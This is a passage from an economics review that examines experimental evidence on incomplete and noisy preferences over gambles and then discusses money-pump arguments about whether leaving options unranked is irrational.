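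Nielsen and Rigotti take this as a sign that forced choice makes people less coherent, much as Costa-Gomes and colleagues found with headsets. They interpret the two formats using a theory developed by Michael Mandler and by Hiroki Nishimura and Ok. In this theory, a person's preferences are transitive but may leave some pairs unranked. The person can still choose from those pairs, but their choices may then be intransitive. If so, intransitive choices should involve pairs that the person could not rank.

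In forced choice, 29% of the intransitive triples included a pair that the same subject had called equal (a tie) or impossible to rank (a gap), compared with 22% of the transitive triples. By our calculation, 5.2% of triples with a tie or gap were intransitive, compared with 3.7% of the others. If both rates had been 3.7%, the number of intransitive triples would have fallen by only about a tenth. Nielsen and Rigotti write that gaps and ties can explain "about a third" of the violations, but they don't account for how often such pairs appear in transitive triples.

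The 3.7% is also more than twice the 1.7% in the four-answer format, even though both figures leave out ties and gaps. People may have been more careful in that format, where they took about a second longer to state a strict preference than to make a forced choice. Or they may have said "don't know" when they felt unsure, and so avoided some contradictions.

If people slipped equally often on every pair, at least 7% of triples should have been intransitive (our calculation), but only 4.0% were. People could have produced this lower rate by slipping mainly on close pairs. When someone ranks three gambles as best, middle and worst, a single slip makes the choices intransitive only if it reverses the best and the worst, which is usually the easiest comparison.

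Incompleteness alone does not explain why some strict preferences were intransitive even when subjects could abstain, because the main theories of incomplete preferences still assume transitivity. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports that completeness and transitivity also fail together in another set of choices under uncertainty. It notes that models allowing both failures are coherent in principle, but that nobody has yet tested one against data.

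### Do people reverse the pairs that others cannot rank?

Nielsen and Rigotti's main support for interpreting reversals as incompleteness is that people tend to reverse their preferences on the same questions that others answer with "don't know". For each of the 24 gambles compared with (9, 11), they calculated how many people said "don't know" and how many reversed a strict preference. The correlation between the two was 0.83. For gambles compared with (14, 2), it was 0.80.

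This rules out slips that are equally likely in every question, but not noise in general. Most theories of noisy choice also predict more reversals when two gambles are close in value, and people may say "don't know" more often about those pairs.

The link also disappears when we compare people instead of questions. Of the subjects who reported a gap, 94% reversed at least one strict preference, compared with about 96% of those who never reported one (our arithmetic). Because nearly everyone reversed something, this comparison could hardly show a difference, and the number of reversals per person would be more informative. Nielsen and Rigotti point out that distrust of the "don't know" button is an unlikely explanation for the reversals, since people who used it reversed their preferences too. They acknowledge that they cannot distinguish hidden gaps from random variation in choice.

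### Noise that grows near indifference

Economists usually model inconsistent choice with random utility. A person picks x over y if

u(x) − u(y) + ε > 0,

where ε is a random error that changes from one occasion to the next. If x is much better than y, only a large error can reverse the choice. If they are close, a small one is enough.

Errors can make people choose inconsistently even when they have a complete ranking. Suppose a risk-neutral subject is sure that the chance of a verb is one third, and makes errors that typically amount to a dollar or two (a logistic distribution with a scale of $1). They value (14, 2) at $10 and (6, 12) at $8, so they pick the worse gamble 12% of the time and, if asked twice, give different answers 21% of the time. Between (14, 2) and (9, 11), which is worth $9.67, their answers differ 49% of the time.

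Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, tested this account on 103 students in Zurich. The students chose one lottery from each of 37 pairs with stated odds. They faced each pair four times, with other questions in between, and 97% of them changed their answer to at least one pair, close to Nielsen and Rigotti's 95%. But students picked the same lottery all four times in 81% of cases.

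The researchers used 20 other pairs to estimate each student's attitude to risk, then used that estimate to calculate the difference in expected utility between the lotteries in each pair. Students were less consistent when the lotteries were closer in expected utility. But these differences accounted for only about 5% of the variation in consistency, so other causes could explain most of it.

In a second task, the same students could choose a mixture of the two lotteries, with probabilities in steps of a quarter. Across pairs of lotteries, the correlation between inconsistency in the first task and mixing in the second was 0.97. Even such a high correlation across pairs does not prove that the two behaviours have the same cause.

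Individual students' answers matched much less closely. Students chose a mixture in 945 cases. They had picked the lotteries in the same proportions in the first task in only 15% of these cases, and had picked the same lottery every time in 61%. When students had been inconsistent about a pair, they declined to mix it about half the time (our counts from the published table). Alós-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that closeness in value may cause both behaviours and so create the correlation between them. The same could be true of Nielsen and Rigotti's smaller correlations.

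In another experiment, the same researchers asked participants whether they had noticed repeated questions. About 90% had, and 84% of those said they tried to answer consistently. Of the 31 who had not tried, 12 said they had changed their minds and 10 mentioned hedging or something like it. These are recollections, but they suggest that most people don't intend to contradict themselves.

None of this shows that the students had complete preferences. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge that vague preferences could produce the same pattern if they are vaguer when options are closer in value. They mainly object to the idea that people change their answers to carry out a planned randomisation.

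### When chance settles a gap

Incomplete preferences and random choice can also be parts of the same theory. Karni and Safra (2015), in *A Theory of Stochastic Choice under Uncertainty*, assume that randomly selected states of mind govern people's choices, and relate this to incomplete preferences. Karni (2024), in *Irresolute choice behavior*, proposes a model in which people decide according to random signals, so a person who cannot rank two gambles would act on whatever impulse they have at the time.

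In a simple version of this idea, Ana is risk-neutral and thinks the chance of a verb is between 30% and 40%. Each time she chooses, a number from that range comes to mind, with every number equally likely, and she picks the gamble that is better at that probability. She would choose (14, 2) over (9, 11) 57% of the time. An observer who saw only her choices might well mistake her for the subject with a complete ranking and random errors.

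The table shows how likely each person would be to choose differently on two occasions between (14, 2) and an alternative, as the alternative becomes more attractive (our calculations).

| Alternative to (14, 2) | Complete ranking with random errors | Ana, who acts on a random belief |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (9, 11) | 49% | 49% |
| (9.5, 11.5) | 50% | 34% |
| (10, 12) | 45% | 0% |

Ana's reversals stop once the alternative is better at every probability in her range, whereas the other person's become gradually rarer. An experimenter would need to repeat the same questions many times and improve one gamble in small steps to see this difference. Nielsen and Rigotti's subjects answered most questions only once in each format.

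Pairs in which one gamble is plainly better offer a more practical test. Ana never chooses (14, 2) over (16, 3), because (16, 3) pays more in both cases and so is better under any belief that comes to mind. A person who makes random errors would sometimes choose (14, 2), unless they noticed this. In the Zurich experiment, only 4 of the 103 students were inconsistent about a pair of this kind, even though the two lotteries were close in expected utility. This result is hard to explain with standard random utility. It fits Ana's behaviour, but it also fits a model in which a person has a complete ranking on every occasion and their attitude to risk varies between occasions.

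These last two accounts predict the same choices, but they differ on what people know about their own preferences. Someone whose attitude to risk varies has a clear preference each time and no reason to say "don't know". Someone who acts on impulse because they have no ranking might notice this and say so, as 39% of Nielsen and Rigotti's subjects did at least once.

### Being unsure of one's own valuation

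People may also have a ranking but doubt that they have worked it out correctly, which Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber call cognitive uncertainty. In one version of their method, subjects fill in a price list and then say, from 0% to 100%, how certain they are that their true valuation lies in the interval where they switched. The question makes sense only if subjects have a true valuation, and with incomplete preferences they may not have one.

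Arts, Ong and Qiu (2023), in *Measuring subjective decision confidence*, asked people to choose between a lottery and various sure payments, to say how confident they were, and to set the odds of receiving each option. The median correlation between a person's confidence and the odds they set was 0.86 to 0.89, depending on the measure of confidence. People who were less confident in an option also chose it less often when they had to pick one.

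The researchers also made people less confident by using a lottery with four outcomes instead of one with two outcomes and the same average payoff. Experience with a lottery, such as watching 20 draws from it, made people more confident. If people become surer after a few minutes' practice, at least some of their uncertainty is temporary. They may have a valuation that takes effort to find, or they may start without a preference and form one. A lasting inability to compare the two options would not explain the change well.

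### Reversals that gaps fail to predict

In *Consciously stochastic in preference reversals*, Shi, Qiu and colleagues (2024) tested whether incomplete preferences could explain an older kind of reversal, in which people choose one bet but put a higher value on the other. In Dalian, China, 175 students chose nine times between a safer bet (a 70% chance of ¥24) and a riskier one (a 25% chance of ¥80), with other questions in between. They also valued each bet separately.

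The researchers offered students each bet against various sure amounts to find the range of values over which they were unsure. Students could pay ¥0.10 to choose an option themselves or let a computer pick one at random for free. Someone with an exact valuation would want the random draw only if the two options were within ¥0.20 of each other (our calculation), so they should rarely use it more than once. Yet 78% of students used it at least once, and 65% used it at least twice in one of the four tasks, two of which used lotteries instead of sure amounts. The range was wider for the riskier bet, averaging 24% of its expected payoff, compared with 8% for the safer one.

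If these ranges represent gaps, a student should waver between the two bets only if the ranges overlap. Half of the students wavered over the nine choices, but overlap did not predict which ones. The share was 50.0% among the 56 students with overlapping ranges and 50.4% among the other 119. About two-thirds of the students who wavered had ranges that did not overlap.

The ranges did not explain the reversals between choice and valuation either. By this definition, 47.5% of students reversed their preference. Shi and colleagues simulated students who chose at random wherever they had a gap, with the same pattern of randomness in choices and valuations, and only 10% to 25% of them reversed. The simulated reversals were split fairly evenly between the two directions, but in 90% of the real ones, students chose the safer bet and valued the riskier one at least as highly.

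Random errors equally likely in either direction would not produce such a lopsided pattern. Shi and colleagues conclude that people's choices are partly random but also depend on how the experimenter asks the question. This dependence matters less for Nielsen and Rigotti's reversals, because both of their formats ask for a direct comparison of the same two gambles. Still, one format offers four answers and the other only two, which could change how people answer.

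### What people do with their own mixtures

In the first part of Adeney's experiment, participants set the odds of receiving each of two lotteries, A and B. In the second part, they set the odds between A and the mixture they had created. Someone who mixed A and B because they liked the mixture better than either lottery should give the mixture a chance at or near 100%. Someone whose odds reflect a noisy preference should lean the same way again, so if they gave A a 70% chance in the first part, they should give it more than 50% in the second.

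About half of the answers in the first part were true mixtures. Of these, 75% to 80% fitted the noisy-preference account and less than 15% fitted a liking for mixtures. However, the noisy-preference account was easier to fit by chance. Participants set the weights in steps of 10%, so someone who answered at random in the second part would fit it nearly half the time, but would fit a liking for mixtures only about 18% of the time (our calculation). Adeney made a similar comparison and found that noisy preferences did significantly better than chance, while a liking for mixtures did significantly worse.

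The result is stronger evidence against deliberate hedging than against gaps in preferences. Adeney treated people as unsure of their preferences only if they skipped a question. Someone who could not rank A and B, but leaned towards A and gave it 70% both times, would count as having a noisy preference. Ana might do this, because (14, 2) is better than (9, 11) over more than half of her range.

### Watching people change their minds

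Adamo and Coricelli, in *Deliberate Stochastic Choice*, tried to separate mistakes from intended changes in choice by tracking how 49 students at the University of Southern California moved a computer mouse. The cursor started at the bottom of the screen, and two lotteries appeared in the top corners. The researchers took a larger deviation from a straight path to the chosen lottery as a sign that the student was more torn between the two.

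When repeated questions were spread out and students had no warning, 84% changed at least one answer. When the same question came up three times in a row, and students knew it would, 65% still changed at least one. Twelve students changed their answers even when one lottery was plainly better. The inconsistency of these twelve looks like error, because they moved the mouse more erratically when they changed an answer and changed few answers once the repetitions were announced.

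The other 37 changed their answers about equally often in both phases, 2.3 times on average. When the questions were spread out, their mouse paths were no more bent for changed answers than for repeated ones. Adamo and Coricelli infer that most of these changes were deliberate. But a student whose attitude to risk had shifted slightly since the last time might also move the mouse straight to the other lottery, without being torn or planning to vary their answers.

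If students had a lasting wish to vary their answers to particular hard questions, they should have varied them in both phases, but Adamo and Coricelli found no significant link between the phases for those questions. A sample of 49 could easily be too small to detect a modest link, though. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also warn that some people may assume they are supposed to vary their answers when an experimenter announces that the same question will appear three times in a row.

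## Do the gaps come from beliefs, tastes or the difficulty of comparing?

Someone who cannot rank (14, 2) against (9, 11) may be unsure how likely a verb is, how much risk to take, or how to weigh one set of payoffs against the other. The experiments seem to give conflicting evidence about which of these matters. When Nielsen and Rigotti told people the odds, the gaps remained almost as common, which suggests that vague beliefs matter little. But in experiments with a single prize, where attitudes to risk make no difference, many people still toss coins and report ranges.

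### Do people with vague beliefs report more gaps?

After the last comparison, Nielsen and Rigotti asked each subject how likely the word was to be a verb, and whether they were certain of their answer. Those who were unsure could add a range. Forty-seven percent were unsure, and their ranges were 19 percentage points wide on average.

Of the people who were unsure, 43% reported at least one gap, compared with 36% of those who were sure. A difference this large would arise by chance about 7.5% of the time. Even if the difference is real, it explains little, because the overall share would have fallen only from 39% to 36% if the unsure had reported gaps as often as the sure (our arithmetic). However, the sample is consistent with a true difference of up to about 15 points.

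Among the unsure, people with wider ranges were not noticeably more likely to report a gap (the correlation was 0.04), although Bewley's theory predicts that they would be. The theory also predicts far more gaps than these people reported. Under the theory, a risk-neutral person with a range of 30% to 40% cannot rank 12 of the 48 pairs, but the unsure subjects whose best guess was near one third left only about 1.4 pairs unranked.

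So either vague beliefs cause few gaps or the reported ranges are a poor measure of vague beliefs. The ranges did not affect anyone's pay, and subjects gave them only after 100 comparisons, by which time some may have settled on a single number. Someone who says they are certain of 33% may mean only that it is their best estimate. Subject 92, who claimed to be sure of 40% and had 14 gaps, might have been quite unsure of that figure. Errors like these would hide part of any link between vague beliefs and gaps.

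### What happens when people know the odds?

Two more groups of about 150 people each compared the same gambles with stated odds, so this test depends much less on what people say about their beliefs. One group saw three cards, one marked "verb" and two marked "not a verb", and knew that a random draw would settle the gamble. The other group was given even odds. Nielsen and Rigotti live-streamed the draws so subjects could check them, but nobody watched.

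Only 11% of these people were unsure of their belief, but 37% reported at least one gap, compared with 39% in the main experiment, so most of these gaps cannot come from unknown odds.

The share of people with gaps can stay the same, though, even when the number of gaps per person changes. When Ana is vague about both the odds and her attitude to risk, she cannot rank 26 of the 48 pairs. If an experimenter tells her that the chance is exactly 40%, she cannot rank 14. That removes nearly half of her gaps, but she still counts as one person with gaps.

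Nielsen and Rigotti therefore also compared how often unsure people from the main experiment and sure people from the new groups said "don't know" about a pair. They matched participants across the two sets by the participants' best guesses.

| Best guess | Unsure, odds not stated | Sure, odds stated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Near one third | 2.9% of pairs (92 people) | 3.1% of pairs (117 people) |
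| Near one half | 3.0% of pairs (50 people) | 2.0% of pairs (126 people) |

The stated odds made no difference near one third, but gaps were a third less common near one half, with a reported p-value of 0.0066. We get nearly the same p-value by treating every answer as independent, which is wrong here because a minority of people gave all the "don't know" answers. The evidence for a difference is therefore weaker than the p-value suggests.

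It is also unclear whether vaguer beliefs explain why gaps were more common when the odds were not stated. Ties fell too when the odds were stated, from 5.1% to 3.5%, whereas Bewley's theory predicts that they should rise. A risk-neutral person who is sure of an even chance is indifferent between (9, 11) and (12, 8), since both have an expected value of 10. If that person is even slightly unsure of the odds, the theory implies that they cannot rank the two, so the tie becomes a gap. Stating the odds may simply have made people more decisive.

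Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that most gaps come from vague tastes. They reach this conclusion by elimination, considering only beliefs and tastes as possible sources. Their results are good evidence that unknown odds added few gaps in this experiment, but weaker evidence that people were unsure how much risk they wanted to take.

### Experiments with only one prize

Cettolin and Riedl's coin experiment suggests that vague tastes are not the only source of the gaps. Both urns paid €15 or nothing, so anyone who likes money should prefer the urn with the better chance of winning, however unsure they are how they feel about risk. Vague tastes therefore cannot make the urns hard to rank, yet 48% of subjects repeatedly used the coin to choose between them.

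When a sure €7.50 replaced the unknown urn, only 10% of subjects tossed a coin repeatedly. In this version subjects can have vague tastes but not vague beliefs. Suppose a subject is unsure whether to be risk-neutral or to value money by its square root. A risk-neutral person would prefer the urn if it held more than 50 winning balls, while someone who valued money by its square root would need more than about 71. The unsure subject therefore cannot rank the options in the four rows from 55 to 70 winning balls, and has reason to toss repeatedly. Few people did, which suggests that tastes this vague are rare or that people don't express them by tossing a coin.

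Agranov and Ortoleva's results favour the second explanation, since 72% of their subjects mixed a lottery with a sure sum in more than one row when they had a neutral scale. We therefore can't use the 10% to estimate how many people have vague tastes.

Tastes could not matter in Halevy and colleagues' shape bets either, but subjects still reported an interval in 41% of rounds. Only 25 of the 218 subjects behaved in every round as if they had an exact probability. Some of the intervals are consistent with complete preferences and ambiguity aversion, so not all of them are gaps.

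### Can both findings be right?

The payoffs explain part of the conflict. Nielsen and Rigotti's gambles usually involved four different sums of money, so subjects had to weigh a higher average against a lower risk. With a single prize, subjects only have to judge which option is more likely to win. Each experiment can detect only the kinds of vagueness that matter for its gambles, so we can't infer from either how common each kind is in general.

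The two experiments also used different events. In Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment, most beliefs clustered around one third, the share of verbs in the list of recent words. Anyone who trusted the list had nearly as good a guide to the odds as the people who saw the cards. Cettolin and Riedl's subjects had no such record for the unknown urn. Stating the odds may have changed little in Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment because people already had a good idea of them.

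People like Ben, who toss a coin to hedge against unknown odds, have no reason to do so once they know the odds. The fall from 48% to 10% therefore reflects both fewer gaps and less need to hedge. But in Cettolin and Riedl's later experiment, roughly a quarter of all subjects seemed to have gaps that a liking for randomising could not explain, which is still more than the 10% with known odds.

Nielsen and Rigotti's method is less likely to pick up hedging, because saying "don't know" does not protect people against unknown odds. But it misses anyone with a vague belief who adopts a probability of one third as a rule of thumb and uses it to rank every pair.

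### An experiment to separate beliefs from tastes

To find out which explanation is right, an experimenter would have to measure vague beliefs and vague tastes in the same people, using the same gambles. Karni and Vierø's three intervals offer a way to do this. Suppose the experimenter presents the gamble (14, 2), first without stating the odds and then saying that the chance of a verb is one third. The table shows how wide the unranked intervals would be for three versions of Ana (our calculations from the earlier examples).

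| What Ana is vague about | Against known-odds lotteries | Against sure sums, odds unstated | Against sure sums, odds stated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beliefs only (30% to 40%, risk-neutral) | 10 points | $1.20 | $0 |
| Tastes only (one third, linear to logarithmic utility) | 0 points | $2.68 | $2.68 |
| Both | 10 points | $3.97 | $2.68 |

The experimenter should run this experiment with both the word of the day and an opaque urn. If belief intervals are wider for the urn, the choice of event explains part of the conflict. Some subjects should have the option to say "don't know", and others the option to toss a coin. If only the coin group shows wide intervals for the urn, hedging is the more likely explanation.

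Changing the prizes provides a further check, because under Galaabaatar and Karni's theory the prizes should not affect the belief interval. If the interval widened when the prizes changed from $10 and $0 to $14 and $2, vague beliefs could not be the only cause.

An experimenter could use Karni and Vierø's schemes to pay subjects for their answers, but would first have to check that subjects understand the schemes. Nielsen and Rigotti knew of no test showing that such schemes work with real subjects, and they preferred a simpler question because their experiment was already complex.

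### Squares and rectangles

Telling people the odds does not make two gambles easy to compare. Halevy and colleagues tested the effect of difficulty by showing each subject one pair of squares and one pair of rectangles with almost exactly the same areas. A subject can compare two squares by comparing one side of each, though the larger square's sides were only about 1% longer. To compare two rectangles, a subject has to combine height and width.

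| | Squares | Rectangles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bet on the larger shape | 58.1% | 55.3% |
| Gave both bets exactly 50% | 50% | 18% |
| Reported at least one interval | 32% | 54% |
| Violated the convex class | 19% | 28% |
| Violated the multiple-prior class | 30% | 51% |
| Median time | 38.7 seconds | 48.4 seconds |

Subjects picked the larger square about as accurately as the larger rectangle, and the small difference could easily be due to chance. But half of them called the squares an even bet, while fewer than half said this of the rectangles, and many more gave a range for the rectangles than for the squares.

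Tastes cannot explain this, because the prize was the same. A simple lack of information cannot explain it either, since people's bets suggest they knew about as much about the rectangles as about the squares. One possibility is that when one rectangle is taller and the other wider, a subject has a reason to favour each and no easy way to weigh those reasons, whereas two nearly identical squares give no reason to favour either. If so, the difficulty of comparing makes beliefs vaguer, and beliefs and difficulty are not entirely separate causes.

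Violations of the convex class rose somewhat less than the intervals did. Rectangles therefore seem to have made people report intervals more often, without making those intervals harder to reconcile with complete preferences. But the result comes from very few images, so some other feature of these rectangles could be responsible.

### Why trade-offs make comparisons hard

Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, offer a more general account of what makes options hard to compare. One of their examples uses phone plans:

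- Plan X costs $11 a month plus $3.45 per gigabyte of data.
- Plan Y costs $10.95 a month plus $4.45 per gigabyte.
- Plan Z costs $32 a month plus $1.60 per gigabyte.

X is obviously better than Y for almost everyone, because the monthly fees are nearly equal and X's data is a dollar cheaper per gigabyte. Comparing Z with Y is harder, because the person has to weigh a higher fee against cheaper data. Yet someone who uses 12 gigabytes a month saves $11.95 by choosing X over Y and $13.15 by choosing Z over Y (our arithmetic), so more money is at stake in the harder comparison.

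In Shubatt and Yang's model, the ease of comparing options x and y increases with

|v(x) − v(y)| / d(x, y),

where v is the value of an option to the person and d measures how different the options' features are. Comparisons are hard when the options are close in value but differ a lot in their features. They are easiest when one option is better in every respect.

Shubatt and Yang used large sets of repeated choices to test whether trade-offs make options hard to compare. People were 15 percentage points more likely to contradict themselves on the problems with the hardest trade-offs than on those with the easiest. They were also slower, less sure of their choices and more often wrong. This held for lotteries, for payments at different dates and for goods whose value the experimenters had fixed in advance. Subjects could not be unsure of their tastes for those goods, so trade-offs must be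 able to cause difficulty on their own. Closeness in value could not fully explain the results.

The model fits Nielsen and Rigotti's finding that the two gambles in a pair are farther apart when people answer "don't know" than when they call them equal. With a one-in-three chance of a verb, (9, 11) and (5, 19) both average $9.67, and (14, 2) averages $10. But (5, 19) is nearly twice as far from (14, 2) as (9, 11) is, so it should be harder to compare with (14, 2). Bewley's theory also predicts more gaps between distant gambles, so we can't use the effect of distance to decide which explanation is right unless people know the odds.

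Experiments with complicated payoffs are more informative. When Nielsen and Rigotti replaced some payoffs with formulas, about half of the answers were "don't know", but the formulas also hid information from subjects. Dohmen and Gerasimou's subjects could see every payoff and probability, yet awkward percentages still made them postpone their choices more often. The standard theories of vague tastes do not predict this effect.

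### Unsure tastes or hard sums?

Shubatt and Yang give two reasons why trade-offs are hard. People may have vague tastes, in that they don't know how much each feature matters to them. Or they may know this but struggle to add up the advantages and disadvantages, which is a limit on calculation. People can have trouble with the calculation even when their tastes aren't vague, as they do with fixed-value goods and rectangles. With money gambles, both problems are possible.

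The small stakes make it hard to attribute the gaps to vague attitudes to risk in the usual economic sense. Suppose someone has $20,000 and is unsure whether to be risk-neutral or very risk-averse, with a relative risk aversion of 10. If the chance of a verb is one in three, (14, 2) pays 33 cents more on average than (9, 11). By our calculation, being very risk-averse reduces that advantage by less than one cent, because a few dollars hardly change the person's wealth. This person should therefore rank (14, 2) higher without hesitation.

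Vague tastes can produce gaps at these stakes only if people judge the payoffs without regard to their wealth, as Ana does when she applies logarithmic utility to $2 and $14. Many people probably do. But they are then unsure how much a bad outcome of $2 should count against a good one of $14, which is hard to tell apart from not knowing how to combine the numbers.

Attitudes to risk also appear to change with the question. When Shubatt and Yang's subjects priced lotteries in money, they seemed to give small probabilities too much weight. When they stated the chance of winning that would make a lottery worth as much as a sure sum, they seemed to give small probabilities too little weight. Shubatt and Yang explain both patterns with a single set of preferences and a tendency for answers to drift towards the middle of the list of options when a comparison is hard. An experimenter who used both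 methods could therefore mistake this drift for two conflicting attitudes to risk.

However, limits on calculation do not by themselves explain why people say "don't know". In Shubatt and Yang's model, a person has an imperfect impression of which option is better and chooses accordingly. Halevy and colleagues make a similar point about models in which learning about the options takes effort. Once people in these models stop learning, they almost always prefer one option, so they have no reason to report an interval. To explain the gaps, these models would need a further assumption, such as that people prefer not to commit themselves when their impression is weak.

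An experimenter could separate the effects of tastes and arithmetic by removing each in turn. The first test would print the average payoff beside every gamble, so that people had little to calculate but still had to decide how much risk to take. The second would replace (14, 2) with a sure payment of "two thirds of $14 plus one third of $2", which requires the same calculation but carries no risk. If people said "don't know" as often about the sure payment as about the gamble, their attitude to risk is probably not the reason.

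## Is it irrational to leave two gambles unranked?

Experiments can show how many people have gaps in their preferences, but not whether people ought to be able to rank any two gambles. The main argument that they should is that someone with gaps can fall victim to a money pump, a series of trades in which they pay for something they could have kept for free. People can avoid this loss without ranking everything, but every way of doing so has a drawback.

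### People have to choose anyway

Suppose someone offers Ana either g = (14, 2) or f = (9, 11). She is risk-neutral and thinks the chance of a verb is between 30% and 40%, so she cannot rank them, but she still has to take one or neither. In Savage's tradition, a rational person should have a reason for such a choice, and that reason should be consistent with the reasons for their other choices. Having a single probability and a single utility function guarantees this consistency.

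Savage considered allowing gaps in preferences. According to the philosopher Yang Liu, Savage was tempted because gaps would express a feeling of indecision that we may not want to call indifference. He expected the idea to be "a blind alley", but added that only an enthusiastic attempt could settle the matter.

A person can choose without a complete ranking. They can take any option as long as they don't prefer another available one. Under this rule, Ana may take either f or g, but not f when f' = (9.5, 11.5) is also available. Van Hees and colleagues similarly conclude that small-improvement arguments need not reveal a problem for rational choice. Defenders of completeness therefore have to show that choosing this way leads to bad choices.

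Aumann considered completeness the most questionable axiom of utility theory. He accepted that people violate other axioms, but he found this one "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint". Some choices are so hypothetical that a person will never face them, and others are too complex for intuition. People may also have rough preferences without exact ones. For example, someone may prefer cocoa to a lottery with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, but prefer the lottery if the chances are reversed. They may still be unwilling to state the exact probabilities at which they would switch.

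Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, answers the worry about hypothetical choices by treating a preference as a disposition to rank two options in a certain way if one were to compare them. A calculator doesn't store the sum of every pair of numbers, but it can work out any of them. Completeness likewise requires only that people would be able to rank any two options if they compared them. This doesn't resolve Aumann's cocoa example, because the person in it has made the comparison and still has no exact switching point. But the example appeals only to what seems reasonable, and it doesn't show how someone with such a gap should handle a series of choices.

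### Losing fifty cents in two swaps

If Ana holds f', a trader can offer her g for it, and then f for g. She cannot rank either pair, so neither swap goes against a preference, but together they cost her fifty cents whatever the word is. The trader can then offer her (13.5, 1.5) for f, and (8.5, 10.5) for (13.5, 1.5). Ana cannot rank those pairs either, and the second round costs her another fifty cents.

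A complete and transitive ranking rules this out. Someone with such a ranking who willingly made both swaps would have to think g at least as good as f', and f at least as good as g. By transitivity, they would think f at least as good as f', which is false for anyone who prefers more money to less. The trick works on Ana because the gap in her ranking remains after a small change in payoffs. Gustafsson points out that replacing every indifference in an expected-utility maximiser's preferences with a gap would not make the person easier to exploit.

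One reply is that Ana may make the swaps but doesn't have to. She can keep f', or stop at g, in which case the trader has only exchanged one gamble for another. Gustafsson accepts that this makes the two swaps an implausible way to exploit anyone. However, if each swap is acceptable, making both seems acceptable too, yet ending up with f is hard to defend when she could have kept f'. Someone who gives this reply must either say which swap was wrong or explain how two faultless choices can form a faulty sequence.

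Gustafsson discusses an explanation of this kind from the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz. Applied to Ana, the explanation would be that no probability in her range supports making both swaps, because f' is better than f throughout that range. At a 30% chance of a verb, g is better than f', which supports the first swap. At 40%, f is better than g, which supports the second. Gustafsson objects that people can only act at particular moments. If neither swap is irrational when Ana makes it, telling her that the sequence is irrational doesn't help her avoid it.

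### A pump that forces the loss

Gustafsson concludes that the first swap is irrational. When Ana decides on the second, she can no longer keep f' and has no preference between g and f, so neither choice is irrational. But it is irrational to knowingly give up f' and end up with f, according to a principle Gustafsson takes from the philosopher John Broome. So if Ana makes both swaps, the first must be the irrational one. Gustafsson adds that whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what the person actually does later, so the first swap is irrational even if Ana would then keep g.

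This leads to a rule of precaution that Ana should not give up a gamble if she would then have to choose between a worse version of it and something she doesn't prefer to that worse version. Following the rule, she keeps f' and avoids the two swaps, but she is exposed to another money pump. The table applies Gustafsson's design to her gambles. She starts with f' and knows all four offers in advance.

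| Offer | If Ana accepts | If Ana refuses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Ends with f = (9, 11) | Gets offer 2 |
| 2 | Ends with (8.5, 10.5) | Gets offer 3 |
| 3 | Ends with g = (14, 2) | Gets offer 4 |
| 4 | Ends with (13.9, 1.9) | Keeps f' = (9.5, 11.5) |

Ana reasons backwards from the last offer:

1. At offer 4, she cannot rank (13.9, 1.9) against f', so she might take either.
2. At offer 3, refusing could leave her with (13.9, 1.9), which is worse than g. The alternative is f', which she doesn't prefer to either of them. By the rule of precaution, she accepts g.
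3. At offer 2, she is therefore choosing between (8.5, 10.5) and g. She cannot rank these, so she might take either.
4. At offer 1, refusing could leave her with (8.5, 10.5), which is worse than f. The alternative is g, which she doesn't prefer to either of them. By the same rule, she accepts f.

Ana gives up fifty cents at the first offer, although she could have kept f' by refusing all four. Unlike in the two-swap version, the rule requires her to take the loss.

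The argument's weak point is that it requires Ana to take precautions even if she has no reason to distrust herself. Suppose she knows that she always refuses an exchange when she cannot rank the two options. She can then be sure that refusing every offer will leave her with f', so it seems foolish to pay fifty cents to avoid a mistake she won't make. Gustafsson replies that his argument for precaution does not depend on what Ana expects to do, so it holds even if she is certain. But a critic could take this as a sign that his premises are too strong.

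*There are no coherence theorems*, an essay on whether advanced AI systems must maximise expected utility, stresses that the conclusions of money-pump arguments depend on substantive assumptions and so are not theorems. It describes one assumption, which is crucial to the pump for completeness, as "likely false". An obvious one to question is that only the options a person can still reach affect whether their choice is rational, which Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability.

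### Remembering what one gave up

Someone who rejects that assumption can follow the rule of never taking an option worse than one they turned down earlier. If Ana has swapped f' for g, she refuses f. In the version with four offers, she would turn down (8.5, 10.5) after refusing f, and (13.9, 1.9) after refusing g. She can therefore safely refuse the first offer, because she will end up with g or f'. She also never has to act against a preference, since she has none between g and f.

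The drawback is that her choices depend on her past. Suppose a second person has the same beliefs and tastes as Ana but owned g from the start. This person may swap g for f while Ana may not, even though both face the same two gambles. Gustafsson thinks Ana would be weighing a sunk cost, because f' is gone whatever she does.

The economist Mark Machina gave an example in which the past seems to matter. A mother has one treat and two children. She would be equally happy for either child to have it, but prefers to decide by tossing a coin. Once Abigail has won the toss, the mother wants Abigail to have the treat, and taking the toss into account seems rational. Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness, so giving the treat to Benjamin after Abigail has won is a different outcome from giving it to him after he has won. With money gambles, the outcomes differ in this way only if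 Ana minds having lost to the trader, and Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to care about that for its own sake.

He is less dismissive of a related rule, under which people stick to a plan unless they prefer to abandon it. He accepts that this rule would block the four-offer pump if rationality required it, but he doesn't see why breaking it would be irrational. If Ana has no preference between continuing with her plan and changing course, why must she continue? The best answer may be that she has no reason to change course, and that people who make a habit of continuing don't lose money. That is a good reason to adopt the habit, but it doesn't show that departing from it once is irrational.

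Ana could also decide at the first swap that g is better than f'. She would then refuse f, because it is worse than both. Gustafsson counts this in favor of the money-pump argument, because she has to change her preferences to escape. Similarly, he suggests that evidence that people don't let others exploit them repeatedly may show that they have learned the lesson.

### Keeping the status quo

Bewley's inertia assumption is another defence, and it doesn't require Ana to remember anything. Mandler (2025), in *The Rationality of Choice*, argues that people can violate completeness or transitivity without making themselves worse off, as long as they keep what they have unless offered a clear improvement. Ana would refuse to swap f' for g, so the two-swap pump never starts, and she would also refuse all four offers in the table.

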